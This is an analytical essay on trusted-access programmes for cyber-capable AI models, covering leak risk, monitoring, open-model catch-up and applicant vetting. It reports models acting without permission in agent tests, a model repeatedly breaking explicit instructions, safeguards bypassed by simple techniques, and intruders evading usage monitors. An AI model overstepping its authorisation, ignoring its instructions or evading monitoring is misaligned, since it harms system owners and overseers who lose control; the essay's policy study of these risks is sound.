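Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations in April to 200 in June. If each had a 0.5% chance of a leak per year, that expansion would have raised the yearly chance of at least one leak from 22% to 63%. A programme with 5,000 organisations would have a 39% chance even if each were fifty times less likely to leak. Lowering that to 22% would require each organisation to leak only about once in 20,000 years.

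MAPP's record gives a very rough estimate of the leak rate. The programme has had roughly 100 members and one confirmed leak between 2008 and 2025, or about 0.06% per member per year. At that rate, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 11% for 200 organisations and 95% for 5,000. The true rate could well be higher, because Microsoft may not have found every leak. It could also differ for AI accounts, which outsiders might steal for reasons other than hacking, such as free computing.

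The assumption of independence is unrealistic because many organisations use the same suppliers. Suppose 200 approved organisations log in through one identity service, and an attacker can reach their accounts only by breaking into it. If the chance of a break-in is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one leak is also 0.5%, far below the 63% in the table, but a break-in would expose all 200 accounts at once. Both cases average one leaked account a year, but a developer might much prefer scattered leaks that it can deal with separately.

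Organisations also differ in how well they protect themselves. If 49 of them each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one badly run company has a 20% chance, the average is still about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. Without that company, the chance of at least one leak would fall below 5%. A developer may therefore gain more by finding the weakest organisation on its list than by cutting the list in half at random.

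The formula also leaves out the developer's own staff and suppliers. If they added an independent 10% chance, the total for 50 organisations would rise from 22% to 30%. A developer with no approved users would still face that 10% chance.

### Why the number of leaks isn't enough

Estimating how long attackers are likely to have access would be more useful than estimating the chance of "at least one leak", which counts an hour's misuse of an account the same as a year's use by a spy service. By this measure, a larger programme could be safer than a smaller one if the developer stopped leaks sooner. Fifty organisations, each with a 0.5% yearly risk of a leak, would average a quarter of a leak per year. If each leak lasted 60 days, attackers would have an average of 15 days of access per year. Two hundred organisations with the same risk would average one leak per year, but if the developer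 stopped each leak within five days, attackers would have an average of at most five days of access per year.

What the attacker can do in that time matters as much. In Anthropic's test of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 succeeded more than eight times as often under Red Team Access as under Defense Access. If this carried over to real attacks, one leaked red-team account would be about as dangerous as eight or nine leaked Defense accounts. Fifty attempts are too few to establish the exact ratio, but the result supports admitting far more people to Defense Access than to the higher tiers.

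Even fast detection has limits. OpenAI's search of Linux found its suspected bugs within half a day, and an attacker who copied working exploits on the first morning would still have them after losing the account.

### How the safeguards change the odds

Monitoring mainly helps detect misuse sooner, but it can also reduce harm if it stops a dangerous request as it happens. International Business Times reports that OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and limits requests that could severely harm essential services. The Vanguard USA reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work.

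Monitoring works best when a thief uses an account differently from its owner. A water company's account that starts examining banking software should attract attention. But a dishonest employee who does his usual work and takes a copy home may leave the developer nothing unusual to detect. Criminals also try to avoid notice. Google's researchers found one group testing stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, and another intruder disguised an account as an internal billing tool.

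**Data retention**, or keeping records of what users ask and what the model answers, makes monitoring more effective because a request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious alongside the user's earlier requests. It can also reduce the harm after a leak. If a developer discovers that someone stole an account a month ago, it may be able to use the records to identify the flaws the thief found, so that maintainers can patch those first. Employees who know about the records may also be less tempted to misuse their access.

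By default, Anthropic also requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support. The odd result is that, as of 2 December, the programme was open on Bedrock only to customers with an exemption from data retention, whose records Anthropic doesn't keep.

OpenAI requires **approved networks** by default for GPT-6 Cyber. This makes a stolen key less likely to work, because a criminal can't simply use it from home. It gives little protection against an employee, or against an intruder who is already inside the company's network. It also suits companies better than volunteers, whose home internet address may change from week to week.

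Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a company replaces a key every seven days and a thief takes it at a random moment, the stolen key will work for three and a half days on average. The thief can steal the next key too unless the company closes the original security hole.

**User limits** reduce the number of people who can lose or sell a login. The leak formula works for people as well as organisations. Anthropic limits its two higher tiers to 75 and 25 users. If each person had a 0.01% chance of leaking their access in a year, a 75-person red team would have about a 0.75% chance of a leak, and a 25-person team about 0.25%. Defense Access has no default limit, and a company that gave it to 2,000 programmers would have about an 18% chance on the same assumption. Each Defense account is less dangerous, but a developer that counts only approved companies will underestimate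 the risk.

### The privacy objection to keeping records

Defenders have good reasons to dislike data retention. A hospital investigating a break-in may have to show the model logs that contain patients' names. A payroll provider may submit private code, and the model's answers may describe flaws that the provider hasn't fixed. If the model's developer stores all this, it will hold details of unfixed flaws from many organisations, which an attacker might find even more valuable than a single account. Foreign agencies may also worry that a court or government in the developer's country could demand their records.

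Customers may also suspect that the developer will use their records to improve its products. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has told Daybreak customers they can still opt out of having their usage train its models. But opting out doesn't by itself stop the developer from storing the records or its staff from reading them.

Anthropic's plan to let eligible customers store the data themselves would avoid putting records of every customer's security flaws in one place. But a dishonest administrator, or an intruder who had taken over the customer's cloud, might delete evidence of misuse. The arrangement would be safer if nobody at the customer could alter the records for a fixed period and the developer still received automatic alerts about suspicious use.

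I think the developer should keep records by default in the higher tiers, where the classifiers block little. It should delete routine records on a published schedule and let only a few investigators read them. The case for keeping every record is weaker in the lower tier, where the classifiers block much more.

### When the model goes too far by itself

An approved account can cause harm even if only its rightful owner uses it, because a model acting as an agent may attack something the owner had no permission to test. International Business Times reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber without its usual safety instructions, the model did something it had no permission to do in 0.07% of the runs that were graded. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was 5.51%.

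The improvement is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the model's training included a simulation based on the July attack on Hugging Face. The model may therefore do better on similar tests than in unfamiliar situations. Even at 0.07%, a firm that ran 1,000 tasks would have about a 50% chance of at least one going out of bounds. Limits on outbound network traffic, which Anthropic requires for its two higher tiers, can also help because they restrict which outside systems an agent can reach.

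## How soon could others rebuild the capability?

Attackers don't need to steal a restricted model if they can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Another developer might sell one to anybody who pays, or publish an open-weight model. Restricting Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber therefore gives defenders a head start only until attackers have an equivalent. Published estimates of that head start vary from about four months to a year, partly because they measure different things.

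### How far behind the open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) examines two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI matched each to an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for the open models AISI tested in 2025.

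The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. The upper figure comes from "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. V4-Pro lagged by more than the headline range. In the simulation it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the strongest cyber models even then.

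AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just can't sustain a long task. It also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure measures general capability, and a model can catch up in mathematics or office work without catching up in exploits. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability alone at 6 to 7 months. The comparison used GLM-5.3, an open model that Z.ai announced in August. A lag of 6 to 7 months puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced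 Mythos Preview.

Another study compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It found that GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, was 5.7 months behind, according to *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Some of these estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But private testers often use Chinese models hosted by outside companies, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

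In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Because the forecast was about many companies, it could be right even if one of them got there much sooner. On 29 September, less than four months later, Anthropic announced that such models had arrived.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic announcement by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

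*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. When Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine in one session and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention.

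Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, the lead was close to AISI's lower figure.

Other results are less alarming. When the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage operations, the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though the sets of scenarios weren't identical.

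Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the later Mythos 5 and reported a clear gap in exploit-building. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. The benchmark tracks progress through the stages of an exploit, which probably explains why these scores are much higher than 50 out of 410. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 247.

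By August an open model had nearly matched Anthropic's April model at browser exploits, though Anthropic had newer models by then. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0% in Anthropic's tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The article points out that Anthropic sells closed models and is considering a stock-market listing, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues cite as ranking it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

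### How a rival can catch up

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only about two months after GLM-5.2. The company says the two share a base model and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In post-training, a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text practises particular kinds of work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Writing exploits suits this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked and reward the model when it did.

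The practice seems to have helped. On another Anthropic exploit test, GLM-5.2 solved none of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 4%, compared with 6% for Mythos. A developer that already has a strong general model may therefore need only a few months of specialised training to build a similar capability, and withholding Mythos does not prevent that.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. In June, researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, and the claim remains unproven. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after GPT-5.5, which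 would have left little time to copy it.

Restricted access may slow this kind of copying, because an ordinary account provides few exploits to train on if a classifier blocks requests for them. This could help explain the poor results of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, and CAISI gives Kimi K3's score as 32%. The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. If that is right, a developer that wants to catch up at exploits has to do its own training, as Z.ai did, or get answers from an approved account.

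**Better tooling** can improve results without a new model. Security teams use software that divides up the code for a model, runs the model's tests and discards findings that fail. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos found and patched flaws quickly because of this whole system, not just the model. It says smaller models in a system designed by security experts might do similar work for less money. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* partly supports this, crediting both more capable models and better techniques for using them.

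Low prices also help attackers. AISI estimates that a full-length run in its network simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, rather than stalling at the same step every time.

### Finding a flaw or recognising one

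After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security firm AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the models searched the whole codebase or were given the faulty part.

A small model could do as well as Mythos at identifying a flaw in a passage it is shown and still be nearly useless for searching a whole program. Suppose a program has a million lines of code, with one serious flaw in a passage of 50 lines. A tester who already knows where the flaw is can show the model that passage and ask what is wrong with it. To find the flaw without help, the model would have to work through 20,000 such passages. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, somebody would have to check about 1,000 false alarms along with the real flaw. The model might also miss the flaw if the error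 depended on code in two different passages.

Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. It is unclear how many of those flaws the model actually discovered.

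The previously unknown browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with GLM-5.3 are better evidence, because nobody could have told the model where they were. Z.ai has also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, though this is the company's own count.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against treating finding flaws and exploiting them as the same skill. On Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 on the CyberGym task but is well behind at building exploits. A company that only wants to find flaws in its own code may therefore do nearly as well with an open model. The restricted models have a clearer advantage in proving that a flaw is exploitable, the ability their developers most want to keep from attackers.

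### An illustrative time budget

A head start helps only if defenders can finish their repairs before it ends. Suppose a company applies for access on the day a restricted model comes out. It waits one month for approval, spends one month scanning its code, and needs four months to repair the flaws and install the patches, for a total of six months. The company has one month to spare if attackers get an equivalent model after seven months, but it is still exposed for two months if they get one after four.

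The table adds two other applicants, a SaaS provider that can repair and install in half a month and a utility that needs a year. All three wait a month for approval and scan for a month. These numbers are invented.

| | Time needed | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | 6 months | 2 months late | 1 month to spare | 6 months to spare |
| **SaaS provider** | 2.5 months | 1.5 months to spare | 4.5 months to spare | 9.5 months to spare |
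| **Utility** | 14 months | 10 months late | 7 months late | 2 months late |

Approving the company in a week instead of a month would save only about three weeks, so it would still finish late under a four-month lead. Halving the time for repair and installation would let it finish just in time. Four months may be optimistic for volunteers, given how slowly patches have followed Anthropic's reports.

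In practice, the company can repair its first flaw while the scan continues, so not every flaw would stay open until the last day. Attackers also need time to search for flaws and write exploits after they get a capable model.

Publishing a fix can help attackers build an exploit sooner, though. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. The model built exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Users can therefore be at risk while patches are being installed, even if attackers can't yet match the restricted model.

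The lead also starts when the model first comes out, so defenders who get access later have less of it. Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but the organisations that joined in June had it for only a little over two. Outside applicants who had to wait until October got access after GLM-5.3's weights were public. They received a newer Mythos model, which may have put them ahead of the next open model, but they had missed the head start that Project Glasswing was meant to provide.

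Z.ai gave its partners much less time. It first shared GLM-5.3 with a selected group, and it chose to release the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed open release on safety grounds before. That is progress, but under the time budget above, two weeks would run out before the company got its approval.

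### Approve defenders faster, or drop the gates?

If the lead is only four months, a month of vetting uses up a quarter of it. People who want wider access conclude that developers should approve defenders much faster. Others conclude from the same estimate that restrictions do little good, because criminals will soon have an equivalent and the rules mainly hold back people who obey them.

The case for faster approval applies while attackers still lack the capability, because the restriction is then keeping it from them and defenders can use the time. Once criminals can download an equivalent, refusing it to an honest applicant protects hardly anyone. But developers have to judge this separately for each ability. GLM-5.3 can build some browser exploits, yet it completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. A developer could loosen its rules for confirming that a flaw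 is exploitable and keep its rules for running a whole attack strict.

Each stronger model also gives its developer a new lead. The arrival of a rival to April's Mythos Preview is a good reason to relax restrictions on models at that level, but not to release November's more capable GPT-6 Cyber to everyone.

An open model isn't equally available to every attacker. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed. A criminal gang could rent or steal that power, but a teenager with a laptop would struggle to run the model. Restrictions on the best hosted models can therefore still keep the capability from some people after others have found a way round them.

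Faster approval has limits too. A developer that rushes its checks could admit someone who leaks access and ends the lead early. The utility in the table would be late under all three leads even if the developer approved it on the first day.

### The case for open models in defence

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued in April that defenders are safer with models they can run themselves. Many organisations shouldn't send sensitive data to an outside AI company. With an open model, a hospital could use its own servers to analyse the logs of a break-in, and a bank could adapt the model to its own systems and inspect how the monitoring works. Hugging Face says attackers will develop capable models regardless, so open ones keep defenders from falling behind.

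Hugging Face also argues that keeping code secret doesn't protect it. AI is getting better at working out what a program does from its compiled form, which exposes old device software that nobody maintains. If only one company can see and repair the source code, everyone else has to wait for that company. Hugging Face still wants people to supervise models, and it recommends that organisations decide in advance what an AI agent may do and require human approval for certain steps.

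Three months later, the company followed some of its own advice when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has since said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

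AISI accepts that open models have benefits, including private hosting and a version that no provider can change or withdraw. But it points out that once a model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards.

I think both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different decisions. GLM-5.3 is already public, so attackers can use it whether or not defenders do. Hugging Face's advice is therefore sound for investigators and researchers who can't get trusted access, provided they supervise the model closely. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke explicit instructions to reach correct answers, which is a serious fault in an agent with access to a hospital's network.

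This doesn't mean a developer should publish the weights of the next, more capable model. Attackers could use it the day it came out, while the company in the time budget would need five months to scan, repair and install, even without an approval process. A developer that wants to publish could reduce the harm by giving defenders access several months earlier. Governments have so far done little to require this. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber-capable models reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

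## Who could vet thousands of organisations, and how?

Approving defenders faster means checking them faster, and a check can mistakenly let in an attacker or turn away an honest defender. In early November 2026, Fernholz reported that, according to OpenAI, "thousands" of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need Mythos-level capability.

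If 200,000 organisations applied, spending one hour on each would keep about 115 staff busy for a year. Spending 20 hours on each would take about 2,300 staff. A reviewer can look closely at a few applicants or briefly at many, so the purpose of each check matters.

### What a check has to establish

Before approving the payroll provider that wants to know which suspected flaws in its code are real, an AI developer needs to know that the applicant really is that company and has authority over the code and servers it will test. The developer also needs to know that the company means to protect those systems and can keep its account and findings secure. After approval, the developer needs to notice if any of this stops being true.

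Identity is the easiest part to vet. Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number, and prefers evidence it can confirm itself, such as an entry in a public registry. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Authority is harder to verify, because no register lists who may test which system. If an applicant uses Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic has them run a command that shows they administer the cloud account. That proves they control the account the model will run from, but not that they have permission to test the systems they will point it at. A testing firm usually gets that permission through a private contract with its client, and a dishonest firm could forge the contract.

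No document can prove an honest purpose. Past reports and client references help, though the xz contributor showed that a patient attacker can build a good record too. Identity checks can make lying riskier, because a user who has shown a real passport is easier to prosecute. In his June order, President Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (White House). The threat of prosecution won't worry someone whom American courts can't reach, or who applied with another person's passport.

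Developers can test some of an applicant's security but must take the rest on trust. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required controls. Its developer platform enforces a few of these by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. The platform can check whether API keys expire, but not whether an organisation ran its background checks. When an individual registers a physical security key with OpenAI, the company verifies signed information from the key about its model. This is much harder to fake than a ticked box, but it doesn't rule out criminals, who can buy the same keys.

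Companies can change owners and staff can leave after an approval is granted. OpenAI withdraws an individual's Daybreak approval if they turn off the required account security, and they must then verify their identity again. Anthropic lets an approved company add members of its named team without a new application, and its December terms set no expiry date for approvals. If one in five of 5,000 approved organisations changed its owner, security chief or testing team each year, a developer would have 1,000 rechecks to do, or about four every working day.

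### Review times and a faulty check

When Anthropic launched its three tiers on 6 October, it aimed to answer Defense applicants within a few days and warned that Red Team reviews might take a few weeks (Help Net Security). Later that month, its help page gave a single target of seven business days (Anthropic). By 2 December, the targets were two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but Anthropic said Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. It set no target for Specialized Access.

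These are targets, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often it meets them. Companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider get Mythos about five business days after approval, so even with a two-day review they can wait more than a week.

A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose 100 red teams apply each week and the reviewers can finish 80. After ten weeks, 200 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits two and a half weeks before anyone opens its file. If the developer then hires enough reviewers to finish 100 a week, the queue stays at 200.

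In August, OpenAI apologised to some individual Daybreak Blue users after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed their access. It called this "our error" and told those who received an email to apply again, with no guarantee of getting their access back. It didn't say how many accounts were affected. The notice also doesn't make clear whether the fault had approved people who hadn't met the requirements or the correction had removed people who had. Either way, defenders who had done nothing wrong could lose a tool in the middle of a job.

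Max Justicz joined Blue with a photo of his driver's licence, which answers only the first of the developer's questions. The physical key that OpenAI now requires makes his account harder to steal, but OpenAI still knows no more about his intentions. I think such a light check is defensible for Blue, because OpenAI has not loosened the safeguards on its best models there. It would be reckless for a tier where models build exploits on request.

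### Most of the people a check refuses may be honest

No developer has published its error rates, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply for access, 100 of them are dishonest, and a check stops 95% of the dishonest applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

The check stops 95 attackers and admits 5. It also refuses 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, or 495 defenders. Of the 590 applicants it refuses, 84% are honest, even though it is right 95% of the time about each group, because there are 99 honest applicants for every dishonest one.

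The result depends heavily on how many attackers apply. The table uses the same check each time and gives average results.

| Dishonest applicants among 10,000 | Attackers admitted | Attackers refused | Defenders refused | Defenders' share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.5 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 98% |
| **100** | 5 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| **500** | 25 | 475 | 475 | 50% |

Suppose a developer used a stricter check that stops 99% of dishonest applicants but wrongly refuses 15% of honest ones. With 100 attackers among the applicants, it would admit one attacker instead of five and refuse 1,485 defenders instead of 495. That is about 250 more defenders refused for each additional attacker kept out.

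The value of the stricter check depends on what an attacker could do with the access. The check doesn't seem worthwhile for Defense Access, which gives an attacker relatively little, but it could be for Red Team Access, where the classifiers block far less.

A second review of the refusals can correct many of the mistakes. If reviewers reconsidered all 590 and cleared 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers, they would restore access to about 446 defenders and admit about five more attackers, doubling the number of attackers with access to ten. At four hours per file, the review would take 2,360 hours, well over a year of one person's work.

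The calculation is too optimistic because it treats all attackers alike. A check that stops 95% of attackers will mostly stop careless people with poor forgeries. The 5% who get through are likely to be the best prepared, such as a front company with real clients and a spy service behind it.

Developers also can't easily learn their own error rates, because honest applicants complain when they are refused but attackers who get in keep quiet. A developer could estimate how often it approves attackers by hiring testers to apply with invented companies and forged papers, then counting how many its reviewers approved. It could publish the result without revealing which forgeries worked.

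### Who could make the decision

Anthropic and OpenAI currently decide for themselves who qualifies, with the US government involved in some cases. A government could decide alone, or developers and governments could set up an independent body. A developer could also delegate vetting to organisations that already know the applicants. Each of these vetters would know different things and have its own reasons to be lenient or strict.

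| | What it knows best | What might bias it | What a mistake could cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI developer** | What the model can do, and how approved users behave | Earns money from each customer it approves | Its reputation, and possibly lawsuits from victims |
| **Government** | Spies, front companies and criminal records | May favour its own agencies and companies | Political blame, more often than damages |
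| **Independent body** | Only what applicants and others give it | Depends on whoever funds it | Its standing, since it may own little else |
| **Sector association** | Its members and their daily work | Members pay its fees | The trust of developers and other members |
| **Cloud provider** | Billing, logins and who controls an account | Sells computing to approved users | Customers, and perhaps damages under contract |
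| **Auditor** | How well a company's security controls work | The applicant pays for the audit | Its accreditation, and perhaps damages under contract |
| **Open-source foundation** | Who maintains which code | Wants its maintainers to get better tools | Its reputation, with little money to pay damages |

The developer can see what approved users do and suspend an account the same day. This is a great advantage over the other possible vetters, such as an auditor, which can't monitor users or suspend their accounts after its visit.

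But revenue gives a developer a reason to approve large customers. It also has a reason to be wary of volunteers, because one well-publicised attack could cost it far more than many small customers pay. It is unclear whether the victim of an attack could make the developer pay compensation, particularly if the developer had followed its own procedures.

When OpenAI published its plan for wide access in April, its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company didn't think it alone should decide who gets its tools and who gets them first (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). She said it would take some guidance from the White House. But OpenAI's Daybreak terms still leave the decision to OpenAI, and the only outside influence Baker named was a government that also uses AI models.

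### The White House and the 70 companies

That double role had already caused a dispute. In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed official. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) attributes it to the Wall Street Journal.

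Officials reportedly objected because they worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency was among the agencies using it. The worry about misuse was reasonable, since outsiders had reportedly gained access to the model not long before.

Anthropic rejected the second objection. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more parties. About five weeks later, Anthropic admitted roughly 150 new organisations, twice the number officials had reportedly opposed adding. Neither side has publicly explained what changed.

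If the reports are right, officials were weighing other people's applications against the convenience of their own agencies. They also had an unrelated dispute with the developer, Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after talks broke down over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A hospital supplier could wait longer because of a dispute in which it has no part.

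Trump's June order then gave officials a more regular role by inviting developers to choose their early partners together with the government. The law firm A&O Shearman argues in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that this effectively gives the government a say in who gets early access. The order rules out reading the invitation as a licensing requirement.

The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that loses its place because of an official's advice can't sue under it. The order doesn't require officials to give reasons either. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework as having taken shape behind closed doors.

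The best argument for involving a government is that it knows things a company can't find out. A developer can confirm that a testing firm exists and has clients, but an intelligence agency may know that the firm's owner works for a foreign military. That knowledge is most useful in the highest tier, where one bad approval could do great harm and there are few applicants to check.

A government would struggle to do the same for thousands of water companies. The cybersecurity agency CISA would be a natural choice to vet them because it works closely with utilities. But in September it was still trying to rebuild after last year's staff cuts, and about 250 of its prospective hires were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

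### Applicants outside the United States

US officials help review applications for Specialized Access, so a French grid operator that wants it needs the goodwill of a foreign government. Anthropic doesn't explain how much of an application those officials see. Any intelligence service would be interested in a list of attacks an operator wants to try on its own grid, so some operators may prefer not to apply.

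In October, while discussing this tier, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. This suggests that officials have some influence over how quickly foreign applicants get in. Weaker evidence suggests that foreign organisations had already waited longer for one model. A summary on a Korean forum for users of the programming tool PyTorch, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), claims that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had an earlier Mythos model by then.

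Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in the other regions under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Part of the reason may be practical, since an identity check requires someone who can recognise and confirm local documents. Honest researchers in those regions are effectively refused, and they can't do anything to improve their applications.

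Approved foreigners also face the risk that policy will change. Since 2007 the US Commerce Department has been able to name a foreign site a "validated end-user", which lets American suppliers ship certain goods there without a separate licence each time. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had this status for their chip plants in China. In August 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year, calling the arrangement a loophole that disadvantaged American firms. The two companies could therefore have lost the status even if they had kept every promise they made.

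A foreign organisation could reduce its dependence on Washington if its own national cyber agency vouched for it. CERT Polska, for example, knows Polish networks and can read Polish business records, which an AI developer in California would find slow and expensive to check. But a government could also vouch for its own front companies. A developer would have to decide which governments to believe, and its list would probably look much like Washington's list of allies.

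### What security clearances and FedRAMP suggest

The American security clearance system shows how slow thorough vetting can be at scale. The US government relies on more than four million people with clearances, according to testimony by Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* reports the GAO's finding that, as of early 2025, the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114. That is almost seven months, about as long as AISI's upper estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, so a defender who waited that long for a restricted model might receive it just as attackers got an equivalent for free.

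Trusted access doesn't need anything so thorough. Investigators may ask an applicant's neighbours, friends and former employers about the applicant's finances and drug use, and nobody proposes this for a maintainer of a compression library. The 206 days suggest how slow vetting could become if every case needed a trained investigator.

Computers haven't fixed the vetting process so far. After hackers broke into the government's personnel office in 2015, the Defense Department began building a new computer system to manage vetting. It planned to finish in 2019 but now expects to finish in 2027 or fiscal year 2028. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the system by fiscal year 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, according to *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (Collins, 2026).

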